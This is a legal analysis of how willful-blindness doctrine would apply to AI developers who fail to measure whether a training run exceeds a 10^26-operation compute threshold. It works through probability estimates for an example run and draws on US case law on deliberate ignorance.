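Erben and colleagues divide the development of a large model into six "knowledge points", and the developer can estimate training compute better at each successive one. They wanted to work out when an EU provider should have to notify the Commission, so they don't discuss criminal evidence. The last column of this table adds the records a firm would ordinarily create at each point.

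| Knowledge point | Timing | What the developer can know | Likely records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate parameter count, the most compute available | Chip reservations, board papers requesting money |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Design documents, draft budget |
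| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested settings, estimates based on trial runs | Scaling forecasts, utilisation in the trials |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed hardware | Signed orders, launch approval, schedule |
| Training start | Day 0 | Actual speed and utilisation | Dashboards, logs, first invoices |
| Training completion | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total | Last invoices, technical report |

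These records vary greatly in value. A board paper from nine months ahead shows what executives hoped to build, but plans change, and Erben and colleagues rate the uncertainty at that point as very high. Scaling experiments are better evidence, because engineers train small versions of the model, extrapolate to the full size, and learn roughly what utilisation to expect. By the time a provider commits its resources, it should have the cluster's specifications, an expected utilisation for each phase, its shortest and longest planned durations, and a method for estimating the total. A prosecutor who finds all of that in one manager's inbox has most of the evidence needed to prove the belief element.

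Erben and colleagues think a provider should give notice when it commits resources, because by then it can be reasonably certain that it will cross the threshold. Their chronology is approximate because developers keep these processes private, and they relied partly on informal conversations with employees. An expert witness could use the chronology to explain how firms usually work, but it isn't evidence of what happened at the firm on trial.

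EU legislators reasoned similarly in Recital 112 of the AI Act. Training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so they concluded that providers "are able to know" before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. But a provider who could have known and never thought about it did not believe the model was over the threshold, and was at most negligent. A prosecutor can use the recital's reasoning to argue that a defendant probably knew, but would still need evidence that they did.

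Erben and colleagues also expect any major developer to keep "careful accounting" of its compute expenses and efficiency, because compute costs so much. They don't support this with a survey of developers, but their economic reasoning is plausible. If the example firm raised its utilisation from 35% to 40%, it could finish the same work about nine days sooner on all 40,000 chips. Jurors may wonder why a firm with no utilisation record gave up such an obvious way to save money.

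### The odds in the example run

Suppose the firm's finance director knows only that it has booked 40,000 chips for 75 days and what the chips' specification sheet says. At full speed, the chips could perform 2.56 × 10^26 operations in that time. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues, a wider range than the 30% to 50% common in large runs. The total would therefore be between 5.1 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the run would cross the threshold at about 39% utilisation.

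If the director thinks every value between 20% and 60% equally likely, the chance of being over the threshold is the share of that range above the crossing point:

(60 − 39.01) ÷ (60 − 20) ≈ 0.52

So the chance is about 52%. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that all the values are equally likely, which nobody has shown. If the director instead thinks 35% is the most likely value, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 20% and 60%, the chance drops to 44%.

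A little more information can change the estimate a lot. An engineer who has watched the firm's previous cluster run at between 38% and 48% utilisation, and expects the same again, should put the chance that the run crossed the threshold at about 90%. The number format also matters, because chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The example run's peak speed is the 16-bit figure. If the firm actually trained in the 8-bit format, the peak speed would double and the run would cross the threshold at about 19.5% utilisation, below the typical range. A director who mistakenly read the 16-bit line of the specification sheet could honestly think the odds were even when an engineer would be sure the run had crossed the threshold.

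The chief engineer probably doesn't need to know utilisation to estimate the total. Suppose the training plan called for 800 billion active parameters and 21.4 trillion tokens. Anyone with those two numbers can use the model-based formula to calculate a total of 1.03 × 10^26 without knowing how many chips the firm has. The formula tends to give a slightly low answer because it leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the training texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues report gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. An engineer who used the formula and understood its limits would, if anything, expect the true total to be higher.

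The 52% therefore applies to someone who knows about the hardware but not the model. It would also apply to the chief engineer if the firm had not set a number of tokens and meant to train until the chips were needed elsewhere. For most engineers on a planned run, though, the question is whether they did the multiplication or saw the result.

Runs far from the threshold are much easier to judge. With 200,000 chips for the same 75 days, a firm that expected 40% utilisation would be planning for about 5.1 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. Utilisation would have to fall below 8% to bring the run under it, so someone who understood the hardware would struggle to claim any doubt that the run would cross the threshold. With 8,000 chips, the plan would be for about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, one fifth of the threshold, and the run couldn't reach 10^26 even at 100% utilisation. There would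 then be no offence, and willful blindness wouldn't arise, unless the firm did other training that counts towards the total.

### What counts as a "high probability"

In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, Simons researched hundreds of recent cases and found that judges almost never define "high probability" for jurors. He thinks it nearly certain that the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant more than 50%. Since a "substantial" risk is enough for recklessness under the Code, knowledge must require a higher probability. The Code's commentary also describes an Ohio law that required only that a fact be "probable" as more expansive than the Code's rule. If "probable" means more likely than not, "highly probable" should mean considerably more than 50%.

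The few explanations that courts have offered, several of which Simons collects, mostly suggest a high threshold but don't give a number. In *Ramsey* (1986), the Seventh Circuit said it takes "a fairly large amount of knowledge" to justify the willful blindness instruction, and warned against inferring knowledge from a little suspicion. The Second Circuit has referred to involvement in a crime "so overwhelmingly suspicious" that failing to ask questions shows a purpose to avoid guilty knowledge. A 2010 Eighth Circuit decision uses a looser test, whether the defendant knew facts suggesting that crime was "probably afoot". In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court adopted Glanville Williams's phrase about people who can almost be said to have actually known. That would be an odd description of someone who thought the odds were barely better than even.

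The best authority for treating 52% as enough comes from export control. American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those rules, proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" in *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). It said this would not change current practice because, in its experience, companies already treated the two as equivalent. An exporter who suspects a buyer is building missiles will probably apply for a licence or drop the sale under either wording.

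The agency withdrew the proposal two years later, after receiving 18 comments. In a notice of the same title in the Federal Register (2006), it reported that the most common view on the definition was that the revisions changed its substance. The commenters were objecting to more than the new probability, because the agency had also proposed judging exporters by what a reasonable person would conclude. More important for a developer facing prison, the 2004 proposal expressly excluded the regulation's description of criminal liability from the new definition, even though the agency thought "more likely than not" and "high probability" were the same in practice.

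On this evidence, a 52% probability is too low. It is hard to say how much higher it must be for a prosecutor to succeed, but the next table shows how it changes with the planned length of the run. The table keeps the 40,000 chips and the assumption that every utilisation from 20% to 60% is equally likely.

| Planned length | Utilisation at which the run crosses 10^26 | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|
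| 60 days | 48.8% | 28% |
| 75 days | 39.0% | 52% |
| 92 days | 31.8% | 70% |
| 122 days | 24.0% | 90% |
| 147 days | 19.9% | Certain |

A prosecutor could comfortably say there was a "high probability" that a 122-day run exceeded the threshold, but nobody could say that about a 60-day run. Two juries might reasonably disagree about the 92-day run.

These percentages are separate from the standard of proof. Jurors have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant thought the fact highly probable, not that the defendant was certain of it. A juror who can't tell whether the director put the odds at 90% or 50% should acquit.

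Jurors who are given no definition of "high probability" may set a lower bar than the Code's drafters intended. *Decoding Guilty Minds* found that Americans eligible for jury service could apply the Code's four mental states fairly well with little or no training, but tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in circumstances where the law usually requires knowledge. Some jurors may therefore treat a serious risk as a high probability, and there was certainly a serious risk that the 75-day run was over the threshold.

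### Inferring what one person believed

The belief element concerns what the defendant actually concluded, while all of these calculations show only what someone could have concluded from certain facts. If a government expert testifies that the parameters and tokens imply 1.03 × 10^26 operations, that helps to prove the total, but it doesn't show what a chief executive who never saw either number believed. Simons cites First Circuit decisions holding that a willful-blindness instruction should not use "reasonable person" language or suggest that the defendant should have known better.

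Jurors can't observe a belief, so they infer it from what people said, did and had in front of them. In *Fofanah*, the Second Circuit's case about stolen cars, the defendant admitted after his arrest that an associate had told him the cars were "bad", and he had helped to load them into the containers. In a compute case, similar evidence might be a message in which an engineer wrote "this one will need a licence", if the prosecutor could show that the manager read it. The defendant in *Yi*, the Ninth Circuit case, knew there was a high probability of asbestos. Asbestos is a useful comparison because people usually can't identify it by eye, and paperwork or advice may lead them to believe it is there long before a laboratory confirms it.

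For the example run, the most persuasive evidence would connect one person to the number of operations. A half-finished licence application would be very strong evidence, as would a presentation promising investors a model "above 10^26", or a spreadsheet in which somebody had tried run lengths of 70, 73 and 75 days to see which stayed under the threshold. A budget is weaker evidence, because a finance director can know that the run uses exactly 72 million chip-hours without knowing how many operations a chip performs in an hour. Job titles are weaker still, although jurors will reasonably expect a head of training to understand more than a head of sales.

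A person can also believe something without thinking about it at the time. Simons describes a man who puts a loaded gun in his briefcase to take to target practice, then drives to work without thinking about it. Most people would still say he knows he is carrying it. An engineer who calculated the total in March and was busy with a hardware fault when the run crossed the threshold in May is in the same position. Simons also imagines a driver who never looks at the speedometer, keeps pace with the traffic and knows nearly everyone speeds, but doesn't think about it while driving. He leaves open whether she believes she is speeding. A developer that expands its clusters to match its competitors, knowing that their models all exceed 10^26, raises the same difficulty. It has good grounds to believe that its own model does too, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone drew that conclusion.

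Avoiding the facts can itself be evidence of what a developer believed. Justice Kennedy wrote in his *Global-Tech* dissent that jurors must often infer knowledge from conduct, because they have no direct access to a defendant's mind, and that an attempt to eliminate evidence of knowledge may justify the inference. The current export regulations similarly allow officials to infer awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". If the chief engineer wiped the whiteboard as soon as a lawyer walked in, jurors may fairly conclude that the engineer wanted to hide what was on it.

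Avoiding a measurement shows that a manager was worried about crossing the threshold but reveals little about how likely the manager thought it was. A manager who thinks the chance is 30% has a reason to stop recording utilisation, and so does one who thinks it is 90%. This limit matters a great deal when not measuring is itself part of the offence, because jurors who infer the belief entirely from the avoidance excuse the prosecutor from proving the belief separately. They need other evidence of how strong the belief was, such as the previous cluster's utilisation or a colleague's warning.

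Knowledge is often spread across a firm. One employee may know the parameter count, another the number of tokens and a third the legal threshold, and nobody may have combined them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed jurors to add up what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank knowingly failed to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. Other courts have been wary of this approach. Even where it applies, combining what employees know doesn't obviously give the firm a belief that it was over the threshold. The three employees may all honestly have no view about the total, in which case none of them could be personally guilty of a knowing offence.

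The timing of the belief also matters. In the example run, the total doesn't pass 10^26 until day 74, so before then a defendant can only believe that it will. This is rarely a problem for the prosecutor, because someone who starts the run expecting to cross the threshold, and hears nothing to the contrary, will still expect it on day 74. But an accountant who works out the total from the final invoices after training has ended did not know it during the training.

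### Honest beliefs that the run was under

An honest belief that the run would stay under the threshold defeats the belief element, even if that belief was wrong and rather careless. In *United States v. Kaiser* (2010), the Second Circuit found a conscious-avoidance jury instruction faulty because it left out both the high-probability requirement and any suggestion that an actual contrary belief would clear the defendant, according to a summary by the NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers.

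The clause about contrary belief is logically awkward. Simons asks how someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a package contains drugs could also believe that it doesn't, and says that this "borders on incoherence". Suppose two people each put the chance at 40%, but only one comes to believe that the package contains no drugs. The clause would protect only that person, although it is hard to see why the other deserves punishment more. Kennedy thought a person could see a high probability that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. That makes some sense for a legal judgement on which experts disagree, but less sense for a calculation of training compute.

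For training compute, the clause adds little if jurors read "high probability" strictly. It matters more if they are inclined to count a chance as low as 40% as a high probability, because it reminds them to ask what the engineer actually concluded.

In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law, even an unreasonable one, could defeat a charge of wilful tax crimes. But it also allowed jurors to treat an unreasonable belief as less likely to be sincere. An engineer who says she expected hardware failures to keep the run under the threshold would face that problem, because Erben and colleagues estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. Jurors might still believe her if she wrote down her expectation before the run, though a deliberately low estimate would raise separate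 problems. They would have good reason to doubt her if she first mentioned it after investigators arrived.

Disputes about what counts as training compute offer a more promising defence. Suppose the final run used 9.2 × 10^25 operations and the firm used another 1.5 × 10^25 on experimental versions it discarded. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring the discarded versions, which leaves the firm 8% under the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, which puts the firm 7% over. An engineer who followed the narrower method in good faith believed that the firm was under the threshold. But if the statute clearly adopted the broader method, a court might call that belief a mistake of law, which is usually no excuse.

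### Whether large developers always know

A sceptic might say that the companies building the most advanced models always know how much compute they use, because training costs so much. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost $144 million, and nobody spends that much without a plan. On this view, prosecutors would have plenty of evidence of actual knowledge against a large developer, and willful blindness would matter only for smaller firms or for runs on rented or scattered hardware.

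Large developers tend to be well informed about their training compute. A developer planning a run at five times the threshold knows the run will exceed it, and a laboratory that wants to compare training methods has to know how much compute each one used. But these habits developed when knowing carried no penalty. A law that penalizes developers for knowing they are over the threshold gives them a reason to keep fewer records, or at least to leave operation counts out of the records that executives read. Engineers could still track speed and cost without ever writing down the total number of operations.

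Large developers can also be uncertain for technical reasons. Casper and colleagues point out that when a developer buys training text generated by another company's closed model, it often won't know exactly how much compute was used to generate it. Where the law counts that compute, the developer has to estimate it, for example from the price. The uncertainty is usually small. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a model that has 200 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the 10^26 threshold. That amount could determine whether a run as close to the threshold as the example run exceeds it, but it couldn't create honest doubt about a run at five times the threshold.

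Continuous training may be a bigger problem for the sceptic. If a developer keeps updating the same model for a year, compute builds up gradually and there may be no launch meeting, final configuration or single budget. Erben and colleagues accept that this would make their six points harder to identify. They suggest asking instead when the provider committed to a programme it expected to cross the threshold within a set period. A prosecutor could look for the same commitment, but would probably find several smaller decisions by different people.

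Smaller and rented runs aren't always harder to prove, either. A firm that owns its chips controls most of the records about them, but a firm that rents can't delete the invoices held by its cloud provider. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies already hold data on what hardware each customer uses and for how long, which a regulator could use to calculate an upper limit on the size of a run. Splitting the work between three providers would hide the total from each of them, but whoever paid all three bills would still have the figures for total chip-hours. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, many more firms could cross the line, including some with little or no finance department, because a run of that size on H100s at 40% utilisation would cost about $14 million at the same assumed price.

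A start-up that builds on another company's model has the most plausible claim that it didn't know. If the law counts the original training along with the start-up's own, and the original developer never published its compute, the start-up may be unable to tell whether it is over the threshold. It might make a rough estimate from the model's size and performance, but that falls short of believing it is highly probable that the total is over the threshold.

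The sceptic is therefore mostly right about large companies but less right about the people who run them. Somebody on the training team at a leading laboratory will nearly always know the total compute. The chief executive may have seen only a cost, a launch date and an assurance that the model would be the firm's largest yet. If the executive knew that the firm's last model used 9 × 10^25 operations, that assurance is strong evidence of belief, because a run 12% bigger would cross the threshold. If the last model used 10^25, the same assurance is very weak evidence.

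## Deciding whether the developer deliberately avoided finding out

Even if a prosecutor can prove that the chief executive in the example run thought the total would very probably pass 10^26 operations, the prosecutor must still prove that the executive deliberately avoided finding out. This is difficult when the firm has no counter and the executive may have done nothing to stop it from getting one.

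### Actions and omissions

The U.S. Supreme Court required "deliberate actions" in Global-Tech, while the Ninth Circuit tells jurors to ask whether the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth". People can deliberately avoid something by doing nothing. A man who skips a party because his ex-wife will be there has deliberately avoided her, though it would be odd to say he took action.

A prosecutor can use the Ninth Circuit's wording to argue that an executive who chose not to have a counter for training compute avoided the truth. The Supreme Court's wording requires an action, so the defence can ask jurors to identify what the executive did to avoid finding out, and the facts so far include no such action.

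In *Patently Unusual* (2011), the defence lawyer Timothy O'Toole noted this soon after the decision. He wrote that few if any courts had previously required separate proof of deliberate actions, and he expected the new requirement to make prosecutors use the doctrine less. He added that the opinion gives almost no guidance beyond its own facts. Those facts are ambiguous, because the most damaging one, Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer, was an omission. But Pentalpha had hired the lawyer and asked him the question, so its silence made sense only as part of a plan, whereas a firm that never counted its training compute has not asked anyone.

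Earlier courts disagreed about whether failing to investigate could count as deliberate ignorance. In *Recognizing "Deliberate Ignorance" as a Form of Knowledge in Customs Fraud Cases*, Justice Department lawyer Michael Panzera (2006) cites appeals courts that allowed a deliberate ignorance instruction only when a defendant had "purposely contrived" to avoid the truth. He also cites Fifth Circuit decisions that allowed it when the circumstances were so suspicious that failing to investigate was enough. In an asbestos case reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1991), the trial judge told jurors that people cannot avoid knowledge by failing to investigate facts that "cry out for investigation".

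This second line of cases continued after Global-Tech. One example is an unpublished 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling about a man named Galvez-Machado. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness testified that people in the van had talked about unloading marijuana. The court held that a jury could treat his failure to inquire as deliberate ignorance.

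His silence looked deliberate because almost anyone in that van, seeing the beach at midnight, would have asked a question. Renting 40,000 chips is lawful and, for a leading developer, fairly ordinary. An executive therefore has less reason to ask about the total compute, and silence about it is much weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance.

### When failing to ask is enough

The leading case for a developer that never counted its training compute concerns a landlord, Nicholas Janis. He part-owned two houses on a lot in Bridgeview, outside Chicago, and a gambling ring used the smaller one to take bets by telephone from late 1982 until July 1983. Janis was a gambler himself, knew the head of the ring, and knew that one of the man's aides often paid the rent. Another gambler, who had less information than Janis, suspected that the ring was taking bets there. The jury convicted Janis of running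 or assisting an illegal gambling business, and he was sentenced to 60 days.

The trial judge had told jurors that they could infer knowledge from "a combination of suspicion and indifference to the truth". Judge Posner (1990), in *U.S. v. Giovannetti*, accepted that wording but held that the evidence did not justify the instruction. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. Posner contrasted him with a landlord who changes his route to work so that he won't drive past tenants he suspects. He also accepted that avoidance could be purely mental, as when people cut off their normal curiosity by an effort of will.

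A developer that doesn't measure its training compute is in much the same position as Janis, the landlord in Giovannetti. The developer receives chip invoices as Janis received rent payments, and nobody hides them or works out what they imply. On facts like those in Giovannetti, the judge should refuse to give the jury a willful blindness instruction.

The mental kind of avoidance has proved harder to apply because nobody can see an effort of will. Posner returned to the problem in *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), the appeal of a man sentenced to 25 years for a cocaine conspiracy after he transported money for someone else. He now thought the phrase about willpower sounded like judges playing psychologist. The court held that the trial judge should not have given the instruction. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, Macias had taken no steps to avoid confirming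 where the money came from, and his duties didn't require him to know, so his failure to ask was not unnatural. But Posner accepted that a failure to ask is sometimes unnatural enough to be equivalent to evasive action.

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit relied heavily on that exception in Musselman, the chiropractor's case. According to the opinion, reproduced by law.co, Carrie Musselman's practice billed Medicare for an adhesive pain device under a code for surgical implants. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the practice $500 or less. Six employees questioned the code. An adviser warned Musselman not to rely on vendors, but she then took her questions to the manufacturer and a consultant it recommended.

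The appeals court was willing to assume that the evidence of outward avoidance was thin, but it still upheld the instruction. As the owner, with her business and career at stake, Musselman had a "heightened" obligation to ask obvious questions, and she had never contacted Medicare or an independent coding expert. The trial judge had described giving the instruction as a close call, and the appeals court deferred to him.

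This makes the Seventh Circuit's jury instruction less protective than it looks. Musselman's jurors heard that they could not convict her merely for failing "to make an effort to discover the truth". But her failure to ask questions was a large part of why they heard about willful blindness at all. The two rulings can be reconciled if jurors separate an ordinary failure to ask from an unnatural one, but nobody explained that distinction to them.

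A chief executive whose company needs a federal licence for runs above 10^26 operations looks more like Musselman than Macias, because the compute total determines whether the firm's main project is legal and the executive is responsible for the answer. A data engineer who was told only to keep the chips running can much more plausibly be compared to Macias. But Musselman had far more warning than the executive in the example run. If no one at the firm ever raised the compute total, Musselman's case doesn't help the prosecutor much.

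Selective attention can also make ignorance look deliberate. In a 2019 case that the Illinois State Bar Association summarises, an experienced shipper named Tantchev said he had never looked inside the containers of stolen cars he exported. The court thought jurors could find that he had purposely avoided giving the containers the scrutiny he applied elsewhere in his business. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a developer that records chip temperatures, hardware faults and tokens per second but not the training compute that determines whether the law applies.

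### Asbestos, PCBs and zinc

Pollution law provides the closest factual parallels because many of its limits are numerical, and someone has to take measurements to know whether they have been exceeded. In one case, at an Idaho scrapyard, the offence depended on whether the fluid in some old capacitors contained more than 50 parts per million of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. William Knick, who managed the yard, had told an employee to bury some of the capacitors. Hundreds more lay in plain view in an adjoining pit, and many were leaking.

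In *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot*, Judge Kennedy (1985) reversed the convictions of Knick and his employer because the jury should not have been given a willful-blindness instruction. Prosecutors had no evidence that Knick knew what capacitors contained, and a man trying to stay ignorant of a crime would be unlikely to leave the evidence in place after learning of an investigation. Kennedy added that the burial of the capacitors, if it proved anything, suggested actual knowledge.

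This precedent is encouraging for a developer, but it has two weaknesses. Kennedy required proof that the defendant had stayed ignorant in order to build a defence, and Heredia later abolished that requirement. Knick also seems not to have suspected that he was over the limit, so the belief element would have failed anyway. The decision is less useful for judging someone who strongly suspects they are over the limit and leaves the fluid untested.

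Charles Yi ran a property company that bought a 204-unit condominium complex in 2004. Witnesses said that when he first walked through it, he was sure the ceilings contained asbestos. The seller supplied a binder with test results confirming this. Yi had an employee get a quote for removing the asbestos, which came to $437,000, and he turned it down. When sales slowed, his company hired a contractor to scrape the ceilings without telling him they contained asbestos.

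The defendant in *United States v. Charles Yi*, who received four years in prison, testified that he had not read the environmental reports, the loan agreement he signed or the relevant emails. He had read one clause of the bank's letter but not the environmental clause just before it. Judge Goodwin (2013) found that a "deliberate pattern of failing to read documents" was enough to satisfy the avoidance element, although he had just quoted Global-Tech's requirement of deliberate actions.

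So in the Ninth Circuit, a pattern of omissions can count as deliberate action. I expect a San Francisco prosecutor to cite Yi before any other case, but it has limits. Someone had already tested the ceilings, and Yi only had to open a binder to see the results. In the example run, nobody calculated the total compute, so the developer had no total to avoid reading. Yi had also discussed the asbestos repeatedly and priced its removal, so the jury may have concluded that he actually knew about it.

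Robert Hopkins, vice president of a Connecticut metal-fastener company, was responsible for a permit that limited the zinc in its wastewater. The company had to send a sample to an outside laboratory every week. According to Judge Kearse's opinion in *United States v. Hopkins* (1995), employees tested each sample first, and when the reading was too high, Hopkins had them discard the sample and take another, or dilute it with tap water. On 25 to 30 occasions, when an employee told Hopkins that a good sample was finally ready, Hopkins replied, "I know nothing, I hear nothing."

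The Second Circuit held that this remark justified a conscious-avoidance instruction, even though there was also ample evidence that Hopkins had ordered the tampering himself. An executive who interrupts an engineer with "don't tell me the number" gives a prosecutor almost the same evidence. But Hopkins's permit required the company to sample its wastewater, so a missing or altered measurement was suspicious in itself. A missing compute total is not suspicious in that way if the developer had no duty to measure compute.

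### General awareness and no duty to monitor

Civil courts have considered whether an internet platform that knows its users often break the law is willfully blind to each violation it doesn't look for. In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), the jeweller showed that a significant share of the "Tiffany" silver on the auction site was counterfeit. The Second Circuit held that eBay's general awareness of the problem did not make it liable for sellers' trademark infringement, because liability required knowledge of particular listings. The judges added that a company may not deliberately avoid learning about such listings, but eBay had spent heavily on detecting fraud and removed listings when Tiffany reported them.

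The same court decided Viacom v. YouTube two years later. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's video streams contained copyrighted material. American copyright law protects such sites from damages under certain conditions and doesn't require them to monitor what users upload. The Second Circuit held that willful blindness could still establish knowledge of specific infringing clips, and sent the case back to the trial court. In 2013 the trial judge found no evidence of willful blindness to specific clips and ruled for YouTube.

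Of the three cases, Luvdarts v. AT&T (2013) is the most similar to that of a developer with no tool for measuring its training compute. Luvdarts sold greeting messages for mobile phones, and customers forwarded them without paying. It sued the phone companies, which had no way to check messages for copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit applied Global-Tech's two elements and rejected the claim of willful blindness. On a separate theory of liability, the court held that Luvdarts had to show more than that the companies could have built a monitoring system.

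Defence lawyers would want to cite these cases, particularly because the platforms won under a civil standard of proof. The comparison is weaker for a developer that has only one run to measure, on machines it controls, because YouTube could not know which of its many user-uploaded clips were infringing without examining them. The analogy works better for a company that trains fifty models a year and believes that a few are over the threshold without knowing which. That belief doesn't count as knowledge about any particular model, unless the company has arranged its records so that nobody can find out which models are over.

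### Conduct in the example run, from weakest to strongest evidence

Each of the six kinds of conduct in the table below could leave a firm without a total for its training compute. The answers assume that the prosecutor has already proved the belief element. They are predictions, because no court has ruled on a case like this.

| Conduct | "Deliberately avoided" (Ninth Circuit) | "Deliberate action" (Seventh Circuit) |
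|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built logging | Only if someone decided against it | Probably not |
| A manager declined a free log | Probably | Uncertain |
| A manager switched off logging near the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| A manager told staff not to add up totals | Yes | Yes |
| The firm split the run so that no invoice showed the sum | Yes, if that was the purpose | Yes, if that was the purpose |
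| Someone destroyed the records | Yes, if nobody had read them | Yes, if nobody had read them |

Jurors can infer very little if they know only that the firm never logged operations. They could infer more if the firm had logged them on its earlier, smaller runs and stopped for the first run that might need a licence.

Declining a readily available log is better evidence because the jury can see who made the choice and when. For example, the training software might have a setting that displays cumulative operations, and a manager might say no when an engineer offers to turn it on. The nearest precedent is the case of George Pabey, the mayor of East Chicago, Indiana, who denied knowing that city workers and city money were used to renovate his house. The Illinois State Bar Association reports that workers left receipts in an envelope at the house and he avoided looking at them, which helped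 to justify an ostrich instruction. The manager's words would matter a great deal, because "I'd rather not have that number" suggests avoidance, while "We have enough dashboards" suggests impatience.

Switching logging off late in the run is much worse for the defence. On the seventieth day of the example run, at 40% utilisation, a counter would have shown about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the firm was adding 1.4 × 10^24 a day. With five days left, the run would cross the threshold unless utilisation fell to about 25%. A manager who saw that reading and then disabled the counter had good reason to expect the run to cross the threshold, so disabling it helps to prove both elements of willful blindness. The firm might reply that the logging software was slowing the run down, but it would then have to explain why it tolerated this for seventy days.

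An order not to add up totals is an action, however it is worded. Jurors could infer from it that the manager knew the component figures were available and thought the sum was dangerous. Verrilli, Caldwell and Stamper's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes a similar episode in the collapse of Allen Stanford's fraudulent bank. Two senior accountants said they had received the bank's reports to regulators but had not looked at them for the relevant information. A budget analyst who reported to one of them was reprimanded for allegedly asking too many questions. The trial judge gave a deliberate-ignorance instruction, and the appeals court found that any mistake in doing so was harmless because there was evidence that both men actually knew about the fraud.

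Lawyers sometimes tell staff not to speculate in writing about whether their employer is breaking the law. That advice looks like avoidance only if nobody then calculates the total training compute and gives it to the lawyers.

Splitting the run across several accounts takes planning, and whoever planned it probably had a good idea of the total. Jurors could therefore infer actual knowledge or even purpose, and willful blindness would matter mainly for colleagues who accepted the arrangement without asking questions. The innocent explanation is that no single provider had 40,000 chips available. An expert could test that by checking where the chips were. If all three accounts were for machines in one building, training the same model, a shortage of capacity would be hard to argue.

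Destroying records is the strongest evidence of a guilty mind, but it is rather weak evidence of willful blindness. A manager who read the total and then deleted it knew the total, just as Knick's burial of the capacitors suggested knowledge, if anything. Deletion after the run ended may show only a fear of investigators, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Automatic deletion after thirty days proves nothing by itself. The clearest case of blindness would be a manager who ordered a file deleted during the run, without opening it, because it probably contained the total.

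For the conduct at the bottom of the table, a judge may therefore conclude that the evidence supports only a finding of actual knowledge and refuse to give the willful blindness instruction. Willful blindness is most useful to a prosecutor in the middle of the table, where a manager has declined or stopped a measurement and there is no proof that anyone saw the result.

### Innocent reasons for not measuring

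Cost is the least convincing excuse for not measuring compute. Engineers normally track the number of tokens processed already, and a counter only has to multiply that number by a constant. If setting this up took an afternoon and $1,000 of someone's time, it would add about 0.0007% to the cost of the run, which was $144 million at the price assumed earlier. Settling every dispute about failed runs and discarded experiments would take longer, but an executive doesn't need that to learn that the total is probably over the threshold.

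A firm that does not measure its training compute avoids the cost of acting on the result. Yi could have read the binder for free, but removing the asbestos would have cost $437,000. For the example firm, the main expense would be obtaining a licence or shortening the training run. When a check costs little and acting on its likely result would cost a lot, jurors can reasonably doubt a defendant who claims to have skipped the check because of its cost.

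Secrecy is a more respectable reason. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's training compute, citing competition and safety. A developer might also limit the figure to a few employees to keep it from reaching rivals. Secrecy explains why most people at a firm don't know the total, but not why nobody does or why the chief executive doesn't.

When a firm has never counted its training compute, I find habit the most plausible explanation. Engineers training a model care about how fast it is learning, how many tokens remain and which machines have failed. The total number of operations doesn't help them with any of this. Before governments adopted compute thresholds, a team could reasonably have gone years without displaying it. Habit becomes a weaker excuse once the firm's lawyers have circulated a memo about the new law, and it doesn't excuse a manager who stopped an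 existing practice of counting.

Under Heredia, prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, but O'Toole explains why motives differ between kinds of crime. Drug couriers have an obvious incentive not to look in the suitcase, while managers in white-collar cases are often ignorant just because of bad management.

A compute threshold with a prison sentence attached would give developers the same incentive as the couriers, so O'Toole's distinction matters less here. I don't think motive should be a separate element, because requiring it would acquit an executive who avoided learning the total purely to keep an investor calm. But motive is the best evidence of whether the avoidance was deliberate. Jurors could usefully ask whether the firm would have gone without the measurement even if the law had no threshold. If so, the firm simply never looked for the fact, which isn't deliberate avoidance.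 The Ninth Circuit's commentary leaves room for an instruction like this because it lets judges add wording that fits the facts of the case.

### Whether an omission should count without a duty to measure

The argument for treating a decision not to make an easy measurement as avoidance is that liability should not depend on a program's default settings. Suppose that one company's training program counts operations automatically and another's does so only on request. A manager who wants to stay ignorant must turn the counter off in the first program but can leave it alone in the second. The two managers may have the same belief, motive and plan, so it would be strange if only one went to prison because of a software vendor's choice.

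The distinction would also be easy to exploit. If only actions count, lawyers can advise clients never to install a counter, and the firms with the most careful lawyers would be the safest from prosecution. A firm that installed a counter in good faith and later switched it off in a panic would be in more danger than one that had deliberately avoided measuring from the start.

American criminal law, however, generally punishes people for failing to act only when they had a legal duty to act, as a parent has toward a child or a taxpayer toward the tax authorities. No such duty applies in the example, although a statute could create one and largely settle the problem. Panzera recounts that Congress created a duty of this kind in 1986, when it amended the False Claims Act partly to make people who claim public money carry out a limited inquiry first. If Congress wrote a compute offence without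 a similar provision, a developer could fairly say that Congress had left measurement optional.

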